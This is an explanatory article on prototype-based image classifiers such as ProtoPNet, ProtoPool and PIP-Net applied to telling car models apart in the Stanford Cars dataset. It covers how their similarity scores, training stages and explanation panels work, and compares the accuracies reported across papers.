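# Explaining Car Model Classification with Prototype Images: How the Explanations Work and What They Show

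## Telling car models apart, and explaining the answer with examples

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that classifies photographs by comparing parts of each one with examples from its training images. After such a network has labelled a photograph "Audi S4 sedan, 2012", it can show the comparisons behind the label. Each comparison consists of a region of the photograph, a training image that the network scored as similar to it, and the similarity score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and trained it to identify bird species and car models. Much of the later work builds on this model, and researchers still use both tasks to compare networks of this type.

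Both are forms of fine-grained classification, telling apart classes that look much alike. Stanford Cars, the usual dataset for the car task, has 196 classes, most of them defined by make, model and year. Fourteen are Audis, and the class list in Hugging Face's *Stanford Cars*, a script that loads the dataset, has separate entries for "Audi S4 Sedan 2007" and "Audi S4 Sedan 2012". Both are four-door sedans with much the same outline. The 2007 car has L-shaped tail lamps and a small V8 badge on each side, below the indicator. The 2012 car, from the next generation, has a V6 engine and so no V8 badge. It has LED tail lamps and LED daytime running lights, and its front wheels sit about six inches further forward. The standard wheels have seven spokes on the 2007 car and five double spokes on the 2012 car, though owners change wheels. Audi also gave European cars new headlights and a new grille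 in early 2012, so two photographs correctly labelled "2012" may differ in those parts.

*3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Krause, Stark and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced the dataset, tested how much such details matter by running several classifiers, all older than today's deep networks, on ten BMW sedans. A method that matches a single template to the whole car had reached 77.5% accuracy on an easier set of 14 assorted car types, but it reached only 28.3% on the BMWs. Three existing methods that rely on small local features scored between 46.5% and 58.7% on the BMWs. In one of the paper's own classifiers, the features with the most weight were mainly at the front and back of the car, where the grille, badges and lamps are. This is a reason to expect that comparing parts would suit the task.

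### What the car dataset contains, and what it lacks

Many cars look the same from one model year to the next, so no ready-made list of visually distinct cars existed. To choose the classes, Krause and colleagues took a list of all car types since 1990 from a popular car website and compared example pictures using perceptual hashing, which gives near-identical pictures near-identical codes. They merged types whose pictures matched and sampled 197 of the remaining classes.

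Candidate photographs came from Flickr, Google and Bing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then judged whether each photograph showed the intended class. Few were car experts. They had to pass a test of hard examples, and while working they could see pictures of the right class beside pictures of similar wrong ones. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* (a poster by Krause, Deng and colleagues) pairs the 2010 BMW 3-Series with the 5-Series, for example. A statistical procedure estimated each worker's reliability and the probability that each photograph belonged to its class, and only photographs above a threshold were kept. A label such as "2007" therefore comes from the weighted judgments of trained amateurs, so a few model years may well be wrong.

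The dataset has 16,185 images. Krause and colleagues counted 197 classes in 2013, but the released version has 196. The standard split, according to the catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images, which leaves about 42 training images per class.

The dataset includes a bounding box for every image, a rectangle that marks where the car is. Krause and colleagues collected the boxes through Mechanical Turk, and the Hugging Face and TensorFlow versions of the dataset both have a field for them. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, used these boxes to crop their car images. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, left theirs uncropped because, they wrote mistakenly, no box coordinates were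 available. Their training and test counts also add up to 391 more images than the dataset holds. The difference in cropping matters when comparing results, because uncropped photographs contain more road, sky and other parked cars from which the network can form a prototype.

Stanford Cars has no part labels, which mark where parts such as headlamps and wheels are, and no object masks, which separate the car's pixels from the background. A program therefore cannot check whether a prototype lands on the same part in different photographs, or measure how much of a highlighted region is background. Researchers who want these measurements usually use bird photographs. CUB-200-2011, from Caltech and the University of California San Diego, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with object masks, bounding boxes, part locations and attribute labels. Schlinge and colleagues tested overlap with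 parts and background only on this dataset because their other datasets lacked the necessary annotations.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) faced the same limit in *Personalized Interpretability*. They could compute "purity", the share of a prototype's image patches that show its most frequent body part, only for the birds, so for cars they had to ask people whether a prototype's patches belonged together. To get around the problem, annotators for *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) marked parts by hand on a random 15% of the images in each class of both datasets.

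Results on birds help show how these networks work, but they may not hold for cars. A bird changes posture and its colours often indicate its species, whereas a car is rigid. Krause and colleagues point out that a car's class almost determines its three-dimensional shape, while its colour varies freely. A network that matches patches by colour could therefore do well on warblers but confuse two red sedans of different models.

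### From a photograph to a grid of vectors

Prototype networks compare feature vectors rather than raw pixels. The photograph first goes through a backbone, a large network that turns an image into a grid of these vectors. The backbone is usually a convolutional network, which passes the image through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. Training a backbone from scratch takes many images, so researchers usually start with one already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. They remove its final classification layer and train the rest further on birds or cars.

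Chen and colleagues resized their bird images to 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone turned each image into a 7 by 7 grid. Schlinge and colleagues used a grid of the same size for cars. Each of the 49 positions holds one vector, called a latent patch, which in ProtoPNet is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. If the photograph were divided evenly, each latent patch would cover a square of 32 by 32 pixels, perhaps enough for a headlamp when the car fills the frame. This match is only approximate, because each vector also depends on pixels outside its square.

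ProtoPNet trains only on photographs and class labels. Nobody gives it a list of car parts, and no number in a latent patch stands for a feature such as "L-shaped tail lamp". Each patch is a point in a space with 128 or more dimensions, and training adjusts the backbone so that patches which help to identify a class end up close together and away from patches typical of other classes. If the shape of the tail lamps reliably separates the two Audis, training tends to place the two kinds of lamp far apart. It can just as well use any other difference between the two sets of photographs, including one that no person would notice.

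A prototype is a stored vector of the same length as a latent patch. Chen and colleagues allotted ten to each class, which makes 1,960 for the 196 car classes. The network compares every prototype with all 49 latent patches of a new photograph, scoring closer vectors higher, and keeps the best match for each prototype. Late in training, each prototype is set equal to a latent patch from a training image of its class, so that image can represent the prototype on screen.

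### Reasoning from cases, during the computation or after it

Case-based reasoning means deciding about a new case by comparing it with earlier cases whose answers are known. Chen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who compare a suspected tumour in an X-ray with typical images of tumours. A car enthusiast who says "that's the older S4, look at the tail lamps" is similarly comparing the car with one they remember. ProtoPNet compares individual parts, so it can match the lamps in a new photograph with one training image and the grille with another.

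The main argument for this design is that the explanation comes from the same computation as the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a classifier after training. A common example is a saliency map, which colours the pixels said to matter for an answer. Post-hoc methods are convenient because they leave the classifier unchanged, but Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that these methods can produce biased and unreliable explanations. A post-hoc explanation may be plausible but misdescribe how the classifier reached its answer.

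A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the classifier uses to make its prediction. In ProtoPNet, these are the similarity scores, which are the last layer's only input. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) likewise distinguishes post-hoc methods, which estimate an explanation, from prototype networks, whose explanation is part of the prediction. Chen and colleagues add that one could find the training images that most strongly activate a filter in an ordinary network and call them prototypes. But the network would not have used those images to compute its answer, so an explanation based on them might not be faithful to the decision.

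This design reduces accuracy only slightly. On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3% of that of the same backbones without a prototype layer. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, about the same as strong classifiers of the time.

That argument covers the scores, but users mostly look at the pictures. The network computes a similarity score for each of 49 grid positions, and a further step turns those scores into a coloured region on a photograph. Schlinge and colleagues describe this step as post-hoc and independent of the model, and they replaced the method used in the original ProtoPNet with another one. Changing the method doesn't change the classifications. A typical display therefore combines numbers from the model's computation with images that a separate procedure made afterwards, and users can't tell from the layout which is which.

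### What the user sees

Rymarczyk and colleagues print such a display, an explanation panel, for a Ford Freestar minivan of 2007. It comes from ProtoPool, their variant of ProtoPNet in which classes share prototypes, so that 195 suffice for all the cars. The panel has these items:

- the photograph that the network has to classify
- a few prototype images, each showing a part of a car from the training set
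- an activation map for each prototype, with colours over the photograph to mark where the similarity is high
- a similarity score for each prototype
- the weight that the last layer gives to that prototype for the class "Ford Freestar Minivan 2007"
- the sum of the scores after multiplication by their weights

ProtoPool computes such a sum for every class and returns the class with the largest sum. In the panels of Chen and colleagues, a box on the photograph also marks the best-matching region. In their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototype head and its wing 4.392 against a prototype wing. Neither these scores nor their weighted sum is a percentage.

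A reader of a panel like this for the Audi will probably believe that the model used a particular part of the image, that this part resembles the example shown, and that the resemblance determined the answer.

The activation map and the box suggest which part of the image the model used. If the colours cover the left tail lamp, they correctly show where the score came from only if the drawing method has traced it back to the right pixels. The method starts from a coarse grid of seven by seven positions.

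A viewer who sees two tail lamps side by side may notice that both are L-shaped and take the shape to be the reason for the match. The network outputs only a number, so that reason is the viewer's own inference. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) includes a ProtoPool explanation that matches the front of a BMW with the front of an Audi, where the cause could be the BMW's kidney-shaped grille or the shape of the lights. Davoodi and colleagues show worse cases, including a prototype that marks irrelevant background and a match between two regions that do not look alike to a person.

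The network multiplies each similarity score by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the largest total. A strong resemblance to a displayed prototype doesn't by itself show what decided the answer, because the sum can include many more prototypes than the few on display, and the total matters only in comparison with those of other classes. The woodpecker example includes part of the calculation for a competing class, but the Freestar panel gives only the Freestar's total. For the 2012 Audi, the most important total to compare may well be that of the 2007 Audi. A door or roofline that resembles a 2012 training image may resemble a 2007 one almost as closely, in which case it adds a large number to both totals and does little to choose between them.

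## How the network scores similarity and chooses a car model

ProtoPNet chooses a car model by adding up the scores for each prototype's best match. How much each match counts depends on the scoring formula and the last layer's weights.

### From distance to similarity score

The comparison starts with a squared distance, d². To compute it for one prototype and one latent patch, the network subtracts the two vectors number by number, squares each difference and adds up the squares. Chen and colleagues turn this distance into a similarity score with the formula

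log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant. If the two vectors are identical, d² is 0 and the score is log(1/ε), which is 9.21 when ε is 0.0001. Without ε, a perfect match would have an infinite score, and Rymarczyk and colleagues describe the constant as a way to avoid numerical instability. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the score approaches 0.

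The score rises steeply as a match becomes nearly perfect. With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.40, 0.01 gives 4.61 and 0.001 gives 6.81. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 adds more to the score than going from 1 to 0.1, although the change in d² is a hundred times smaller. With this ε, the woodpecker's head that scored 6.499 in the panel of Chen and colleagues would have a squared distance of about 0.0014 from its prototype. The highest score displayed for the competing species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, is 2.452, which would mean a squared distance of about 0.094.

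The 49 scores of one prototype form its activation map, and the network uses only the largest in its decision. A car with two matching tail lamps in view therefore scores no higher than a car with one. The location of the best match does not matter either. A prototype that comes from a tail lamp will usually match tail lamps, but if the closest patch is on another car in the background, the score comes from that patch.

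### A worked example with two cars

Suppose a network classifies cars as one of two models, A or B, and has three prototypes for each: a grille, a headlamp and a wheel. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own model and 0 for the other in the last layer, and ε is 0.0001. The distances below are invented.

| Part | d² to A's prototype | Score for A | d² to B's prototype | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
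| Grille | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.3 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Headlamp | 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 5.53 | | 3.08 | 2.45 |

(The totals and leads come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded ones would give.)

The network chooses A. It converts the totals to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives A 92% and B 8%. The probabilities depend only on A's lead over B, so adding 10 to both totals would not change them.

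The grille accounts for 64% of A's lead over B. The wheel contributes about an eighth of A's total score but only 7% of the lead, because it matches B's wheel prototype almost as well as it matches A's. A panel that lists only the scores for A would overstate how much the wheel helped the network choose A over B.

Because the formula favours very close matches, a single part can also change the result. Suppose the owner has fitted model B's standard wheels, and the new wheel lies at a squared distance of 0.001 from B's wheel prototype. The wheel's score for B rises from 0.51 to 6.81, which brings B's total to 9.38, well above A's 5.53, even though the grille and headlamp still match A better. With ten prototypes per class instead of three, one part has less influence, but it can still change the result when the totals are otherwise close.

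Trained networks produce score sheets of the same form. In the woodpecker example, the network multiplies the head's score of 6.499 by a weight of 1.180 to get 7.669 points. The correct species totals 32.736 points, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, includes a sheet for a car, a 2008 Acura TL Type-S. Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, has two sets of prototypes for every class. The "support" prototypes resemble those of similar classes, which helps with difficult distinctions, while training pushes the "trivial" prototypes away from other classes. For the Acura, the support prototypes respond mostly to the fog light and the headlight, and the trivial ones to the window and the wheel. The largest contribution shown is 4.078 × 1.127 = 4.596. The support prototypes contribute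 17.840 points and the trivial ones 16.698, for a total of 34.538.

All four weights on the Acura's sheet are between 1.02 and 1.13, so the differences between the contributions come mainly from the similarity scores. Like the Freestar panel, the sheet has no total for any other car, so it doesn't show how close the ordinary Acura TL came to being chosen.

### How training produces the scores

The scores are useful only if patches from different car models, such as the two Audis, lie near different prototypes. Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages to achieve this.

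The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together and keeps the last layer fixed. It minimises a sum of three terms, each averaged over the images. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In the example above, if the car is an A, this is −log 0.92, or about 0.08, and it would be far larger if the network had given B the higher probability. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the correct class. In the example it is 0.05, the distance to A's grille. The separation cost is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any patch and any prototype of another class, here −0.3. Lowering the cluster cost pulls some patch of each car towards a prototype of its own class, and lowering the separation cost pushes the car's patches away from the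 prototypes of other classes.

The cluster and separation costs each depend on a single closest pair per image, so for this photograph the cluster cost has no effect on A's headlamp or wheel prototype. None of the costs requires the ten prototypes of a class to differ from one another, and they often end up on the same part. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, show a ProtoPNet for birds in which three of the four most activated prototypes cover overlapping regions near the wing. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute the problem to the cross-entropy itself, which late in training pushes all the features of a class towards their common mean, along with any prototypes that are free to move. Ten similarity scores may therefore provide far fewer than ten separate pieces of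 evidence.

During this stage, each prototype has a fixed starting weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A close match to a prototype of the 2007 S4 therefore lowers a photograph's total for the 2012 S4. If S is the sum of a class's own scores and T is the sum of all scores in the network, the class total is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. Every class loses the same 0.5T, so the classes rank as they would by S alone, but the gaps between them are 50% larger. In the two-car example, A's total becomes 3.99 and B's 0.31. A's lead rises from 2.45 to 3.68, and its probability rises from 92% to about 98%.

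Chen and colleagues use the negative weights and the separation cost to steer prototypes towards features that only one class has. If a prototype of the 2012 Audi shows a part of the door that looks the same on the 2007 car, photographs of the 2007 car will match it too, which raises both the classification cost and the separation cost. This makes prototypes of shared features less likely, though it doesn't rule them out.

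The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of its class. The third stage refits the last layer while everything else stays fixed. For the cars, this layer has 196 × 1,960 = 384,160 weights, of which 382,200 link a prototype to a class other than its own. Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute size of these 382,200 weights to the cross-entropy loss, and this moves most of them from −0.5 to about 0. They do this to avoid explanations of the form "this is a 2012 S4 because it doesn't have the tail lamps of some other car". With the rest of the network fixed, the problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

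In an experiment on birds, Wang and colleagues removed 666 prototypes from a ProtoPNet, using a procedure meant to find those that respond to background. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, and refitting the last layer brought it back to 78.0%. The network was therefore almost as accurate without a third of its prototypes once the other weights had adapted.

### What later networks change

Researchers have since altered nearly every part of this computation. One of the simplest changes is to compare the directions of two vectors instead of the distance between them. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. This can change which prototype scores higher. For example, a latent patch (0.4, 0.4) has squared distances of 0.32 and 0.16 from the prototypes (0.8, 0.8) and (0.4, 0), so ProtoPNet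 scores the second prototype higher, at 1.98 against 1.42. The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.71, so the first prototype scores higher. If poor light weakened all the features of a headlamp in the same proportion, its distances to the prototypes would change but its cosine similarities would stay the same.

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares the two measures on Stanford Cars using the same ResNet-50 backbone. The plain network reaches 85.2% accuracy, cosine prototypes 79.6%, and ProtoPNet's distance-based prototypes only 36.2%. This is weak evidence against the distance formula, because several other groups report between 86% and 90% for ProtoPNet on cars. The distance version probably needs more careful training than it received in this comparison.

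TesNet, from 2021, uses a different similarity measure. To reduce duplicate prototypes, its training also includes a loss term that pushes the prototypes of each class towards being orthogonal (at right angles to one another). *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) describes TesNet's measure as cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues, who use the same measure in their own car network, call it a projection metric, and the scores they print for the Acura are far above 1, the maximum for a cosine. Readers therefore can't assume that two networks' scores have the same range, even if their measures are described as the same kind.

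Jia and colleagues go further with a network called AMP, which keeps the prototypes of a class exactly orthogonal at every step of training, so ten prototypes can't collapse into one direction. AMP also learns a weight for each prototype and sets the weights of superfluous ones to zero, which typically leaves four active prototypes per car model. Without the orthogonality constraint, accuracy on cars with a ResNet-50 fell from 92.0% to 90.2%. Prototypes with different directions can still respond to the same car part, so AMP adds two loss terms, one that keeps each prototype's activation in a small area and one that keeps these areas apart.

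OPAL, by Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), fixes its prototypes before training instead of learning them. Each class gets five directions at right angles to those of every other class, and training changes only the network that produces the features. At each grid position, the responses to all 980 directions for the 196 cars add up to 1, so a strong response to one leaves little for the others. This removes the need for the cluster cost, the separation cost and separate training stages. Each prototype starts as an arbitrary direction with no image attached, and the images shown for it are the patches that respond to it most strongly after training.

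ProtoViT, the network of Ma and colleagues, uses cosine similarity and prototypes with flexible shapes. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into small squares and combines information from all of them. A prototype has up to four sub-prototypes, each matched to its own square, so it could follow the outline of an L-shaped tail lamp, which a single rectangle can't. The network finds the best pair of sub-prototype and square, sets both aside, and repeats the search among neighbouring squares until every sub-prototype has a match. It then adds the cosines, so values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a score of 3.2 out of a possible 4. Training can drop sub-prototypes that don't fit with the rest, and the network scales up the remaining sum so that prototypes with fewer sub-prototypes are not at a disadvantage.

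#### Sharing prototypes between cars

In ProtoPNet, two car models with the same wheels each need their own wheel prototype, and the separation cost penalizes both. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with an equal probability for all 195 prototypes in a common pool. During training, a sampling method called Gumbel-Softmax concentrates each slot's probability on one prototype, and an extra loss term discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class. With about 1,960 slots and 195 prototypes, about ten car models share each prototype on average.

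Rymarczyk and colleagues also change the score by subtracting the average of the activation map from its maximum. They call the result focal similarity. In one of their bird examples, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which gives 5.58. A prototype of plain red paint would match most of a red car equally well, so its maximum and average would be close and its score would be low. A prototype of a badge or a lamp would match in only one place, so its score would stay close to its maximum.

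If both Audis share a door prototype, a good match adds the same amount to both scores, unless their weights for that prototype differ. The match between a BMW and an Audi is an example of what *This Looks Like Those* calls an unintuitive comparison.

ProtoTree also reduces the number of prototypes, by arranging them in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the similarity score determines how much weight each branch gets. A path through the tree is a sequence of comparisons such as "this grille: yes; this roof: no". Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path can consist mostly of "no" answers. Such a path explains the choice of model by features the car lacks, and many other cars would lack them too.

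PIP-Net, from 2023, avoids this problem by allowing no negative weights. It scores each prototype's presence in the image and multiplies that score by the prototype's weight for each class. Most weights are zero, so each class has a short list of prototypes. A prototype can raise a class's total but can't lower it. For example, a V8 badge on the side can raise the total for the 2007 Audi S4, but it can't lower the total for the 2012 S4, which has no such badge. This makes the sheets easier to read, but the network can use a missing or unexpected part only indirectly, through the points that some other car gains or fails to gain.

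#### Adding prototypes to a network that is already trained

The networks described so far learn their features with the prototype computation in place. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) instead builds prototypes from the features of a finished classifier. It leaves the backbone unchanged and first learns a collection of typical feature vectors, roughly ten times as many as there are classes. Each vector moves towards the latent patches closest to it. A new last layer then scores how strongly each vector is present and combines the scores with non-negative weights, as in PIP-Net. The old last layer plays no part in the new predictions, so the similarity scores determine the prediction. Because the backbone needs no further training, each pass through the bird dataset took about half as long.

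*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) keeps the original classifier's last layer. In an ordinary classifier, each class has a weight vector, and the class score is the average match between this vector and all latent patches. The paper splits each vector into a sum of prototypes, for example three, whose contributions add up exactly to the original class score, so every prediction stays the same. Every patch contributes to the score because it is an average, whereas ProtoPNet displays a whole activation map but uses only its peak for the score.

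Many different sets of three vectors add up to the same weight vector, so the exact sum is limited evidence for any one set. Tan and colleagues choose theirs by a method that tends to find object parts, but these parts alone reach only 16.4% accuracy on ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 backbone and three prototypes per class. Accuracy returns to the original 75.1% only after the method spreads the unexplained remainder over the three prototypes. Much of the information that separates the classes is therefore in the remainder, not in the parts as first found. Tan and colleagues choose the spread so that the heat maps change little, so a viewer would hardly notice it.

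Both Tan and colleagues and Carretero and colleagues point out a more general limit, which is that prototypes built after training can be no better than the features they come from. If a trained network has no distinct features for headlamps, no choice of prototypes will produce a headlamp prototype.

### Accuracy on cars

Chen and colleagues' single ProtoPNets came within 3 percentage points of the plain backbones' accuracy. Adding the class totals of three ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, compared with between 91.3% and 92.8% for other classifiers of the time that did not use prototypes. The combined score for each car model is still a sum of prototype scores, but it uses 30 prototypes.

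The table gives later results for single networks. The second-to-last column shows the accuracy of the same backbone without prototypes, where the same authors report it.

| Network | Main change from ProtoPNet | Backbone | Accuracy on cars | Without prototypes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | none | ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 88.0% | Jia and colleagues |
| TesNet | similarity measure, orthogonality cost | ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 88.0% | Jia and colleagues |
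| AMP | exactly orthogonal prototypes | ResNet-50 | 92.0% | 88.0% | Jia and colleagues |
| ProtoPool | shared prototypes | ResNet-50 | 88.9% | – | Rymarczyk and colleagues |
| ProtoTree | decision tree | ResNet-50 | 86.6% | – | Rymarczyk and colleagues |
| ProtoViT | cosine similarity, flexible shape | DeiT-Small | 91.8% | 90.1% | Ma and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | sparse non-negative weights | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.2% | 92.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
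| ProtoQuant | prototypes for a trained network | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.6% | 92.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
| OPAL | fixed prototypes | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 90.3% | 87.8% | Carretero and colleagues |

Two networks from 2025 score in the same range. LucidPPN, which processes colour separately from shape and texture, reaches 91.6% in a comparison by Janusz and colleagues, and ProtoArgNet reaches 90.3% in a comparison by Jia and colleagues. The best figure for AMP is 92.5%, with a larger backbone. Combining networks still helps. Wang and colleagues get 93.8% from three ST-ProtoPNets and 94.1% from five.

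Accuracies are reported to a tenth of a percent, but comparisons between papers are much less reliable than that. The plain ResNet-50 should be the same in all of them, yet its accuracy on cars is 71.9% for Carretero and colleagues, 85.2% in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, 88.0% for Jia and colleagues and 89.0% for Janusz and colleagues. This 17-point spread is larger than almost any difference between the methods. Image preparation probably explains part of it. Jia and colleagues crop the cars with the bounding boxes and enlarge them to 448 by 448 pixels, while Carretero and colleagues use 224 by 224. Reported accuracy also varies for TesNet with a ResNet-34, which Rymarczyk and colleagues list at 92.6% and Jia and colleagues at 89.2%.

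Tables that collect results from other papers add to the confusion. Carretero and colleagues compare OPAL with eight earlier networks and measure each against the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny. Five of the eight figures match those Rymarczyk and colleagues published for ResNet backbones, so the differences between those five networks and ConvNeXt-Tiny reflect the backbone as well as the method. Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool at 91.6% among single networks, but Rymarczyk and colleagues give that figure for five ProtoPools combined.

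The most useful comparison is therefore between a prototype network and the plain version of its own backbone, trained by the same people, though the result still depends on how strong the plain version is. OPAL beats its plain ConvNeXt-Tiny by 2.5 points, but its 90.3% is below the 92.4% that both Janusz and colleagues and *HullProbe* (2026), a study of which parts image classifiers rely on, reached with the same backbone. ProtoQuant's lead over the stronger plain network is 0.2 points, or about 16 of the 8,041 test photographs, which is too few to count as an improvement. These results support the view that a prototype layer no longer has to reduce accuracy on cars, although PIP-Net, also in the table, is about 4 points below the plain network.

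Specialised classifiers without prototypes are still slightly more accurate than individual prototype networks. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the best such classifier, PMG, reaches 94.0% on cars, against 92.5% for AMP with the same backbone.

ConvNeXt-Tiny and the ResNets are fairly small networks that learned from the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Larger general vision models, such as DINOv2, learn from far more images, often without labels. Zhu and colleagues used DINOv2 as a backbone for several kinds of prototype network. Their figures are for birds. With this stronger backbone, an ordinary ProtoPNet with three prototypes per class reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the best single networks that Chen and colleagues had trained on cropped bird photographs. Yet only 0.8% of the prototypes in the DINOv2-based ProtoPNet consistently matched the same body part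 from one bird to the next. The prototypes that Zhu and colleagues built by grouping DINOv2's features did so in 61% of cases, with an accuracy of 90.4%.

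## How a prototype gets its picture

A prototype is a vector of 128 or more numbers that people can't interpret directly, so the explanation panel shows a training image instead. In ProtoPNet, the second stage of training, called projection, links the vector to the image.

### Replacing the learned vector

During the first stage of training, a prototype can end up at a point in the feature space that no photograph produces. Projection moves it to the nearest point that comes from a photograph. For a prototype of the 2012 Audi S4, the program runs all training images of that car through the backbone, measures the distance from the prototype to every latent patch, and overwrites the prototype with the closest one. Each class has about 42 images with 49 patches each, so the program compares the prototype with roughly 2,000 patches.

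Replacing a prototype with the closest patch from its class can lower or raise a photograph's score. Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, training has produced the prototype (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), and the closest patch, (0.7, 0.3, 0.6), becomes the new prototype. If the best-matching patch in a new photograph is (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), its squared distance to the prototype grows from 0.01 to 0.05, so the score drops from 4.61 to 3.04. For another photograph, whose best-matching patch is (0.7, 0.3, 0.7), the squared distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 and the score rises from 3.04 to 4.61.

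Chen and colleagues write that after projection they can "conceptually equate each prototype with a training image patch". This is right in one respect, because the stored vector is exactly what the backbone computes at one grid position of one known photograph. Anyone with the network and the training images can check this by running that photograph again, which gives a distance of 0 and the maximum score. The third stage of training preserves the match because it changes only the last layer. Repeating the first stage changes the backbone, so the developers then have to project the prototypes again.

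The guarantee covers little else. The nearest patch may still be far from the learned vector. Two prototypes of the same class can be projected onto the same patch, which makes them identical, so the network counts one match twice. A photograph labeled with the wrong model year can still supply the picture for that year. The backbone also computes each vector from an area wider than one grid square, and a separate step determines which crop of the photograph to show. Most importantly, projection doesn't show which property of the crop the vector encodes.

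### When projection leaves the decision unchanged

Because projection changes the scores, it can also change the network's answer. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't do so for a correctly classified photograph if certain conditions hold. The conditions use a number δ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the prototypes may move:

- For each prototype, the patch of the photograph that was closest before projection is still the closest afterwards.
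- Each prototype of the correct class has a patch of the photograph within a distance of √(1−δ), and moves by at most √(1+δ) − 1 times its distance from that patch.
- Each prototype of any other class moves by less than a certain fraction of its distance from the closest patch. The fraction depends on δ and is never more than about a fifth.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m'.
- In the last layer, each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

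Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most m' log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. The predicted class therefore stays the same if the top two class scores differ by at least twice that amount.

The product (1+δ)(2−δ) equals 2 + δ − δ², which is greater than 2 for every allowed δ and peaks at 2.25 when δ = 0.5. With ten prototypes per class, the guarantee therefore requires a gap of more than 2 × 10 × log 2, or 13.86, and as much as 16.22 for some values of δ. At a gap of 13.86, the network assigns its first choice about a million times the probability of its second. Gaps of this size do occur. For example, the totals for the two woodpeckers, 32.736 and 16.886, are 15.85 apart. But the gap will be much smaller when a network cannot easily distinguish the 2007 S4 from the 2012 S4, and the theorem does not apply to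 such cases.

The threshold is this high partly because the bound adds up two worst cases that cannot both happen. For a prototype of the correct class, the factor 1+δ allows for the prototype moving away from the photograph's patch, and the factor 2−δ allows for it moving closer. Only a move away can lower the score, by at most log(1+δ). A similar argument limits how much the scores of the other classes can rise. With δ = 0.1 and ten prototypes, a gap of about 2 is enough by this reasoning, while the published bound requires 14.7.

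The conditions are harder to avoid. Together, the two limits for the correct class allow each of its prototypes to move by at most about 0.17, whatever the value of δ. Each prototype must also have a reasonably close match in the photograph. A car photographed from the front shows no tail lamps, so a tail-lamp prototype may have no patch close enough.

The condition on the weights doesn't hold during training either, since the weights for other classes are still −0.5 at the first projection. This matters less, because those weights don't change the ranking of the classes. They only widen the gaps between class scores by half, which raises the threshold from 13.86 to 20.8. The third stage then refits the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the effect of refitting.

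In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) trained a ProtoPNet on cars without projection and measured how far each prototype was from the patch that would have replaced it. The average distance was 1.16, about seven times what the theorem allows for the correct class. They report 89.9% accuracy without projection and 86.1% with it. On birds the difference was smaller, 79.8% against 79.2%.

The drop in accuracy on cars may be overstated. Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-50 backbone, but the accuracy they report on birds with projection is identical, including the margin of error, to the one Chen and colleagues published for the smaller ResNet-34. The two columns may therefore compare different backbones. Peng and colleagues also tested their own network, ProtoSolo, which compares whole feature maps and bases each class score on the single best-matching prototype. Its prototypes were on average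 only 0.01 from their nearest feature maps, and projection lowered its accuracy on cars from 89.5% to 89.1%.

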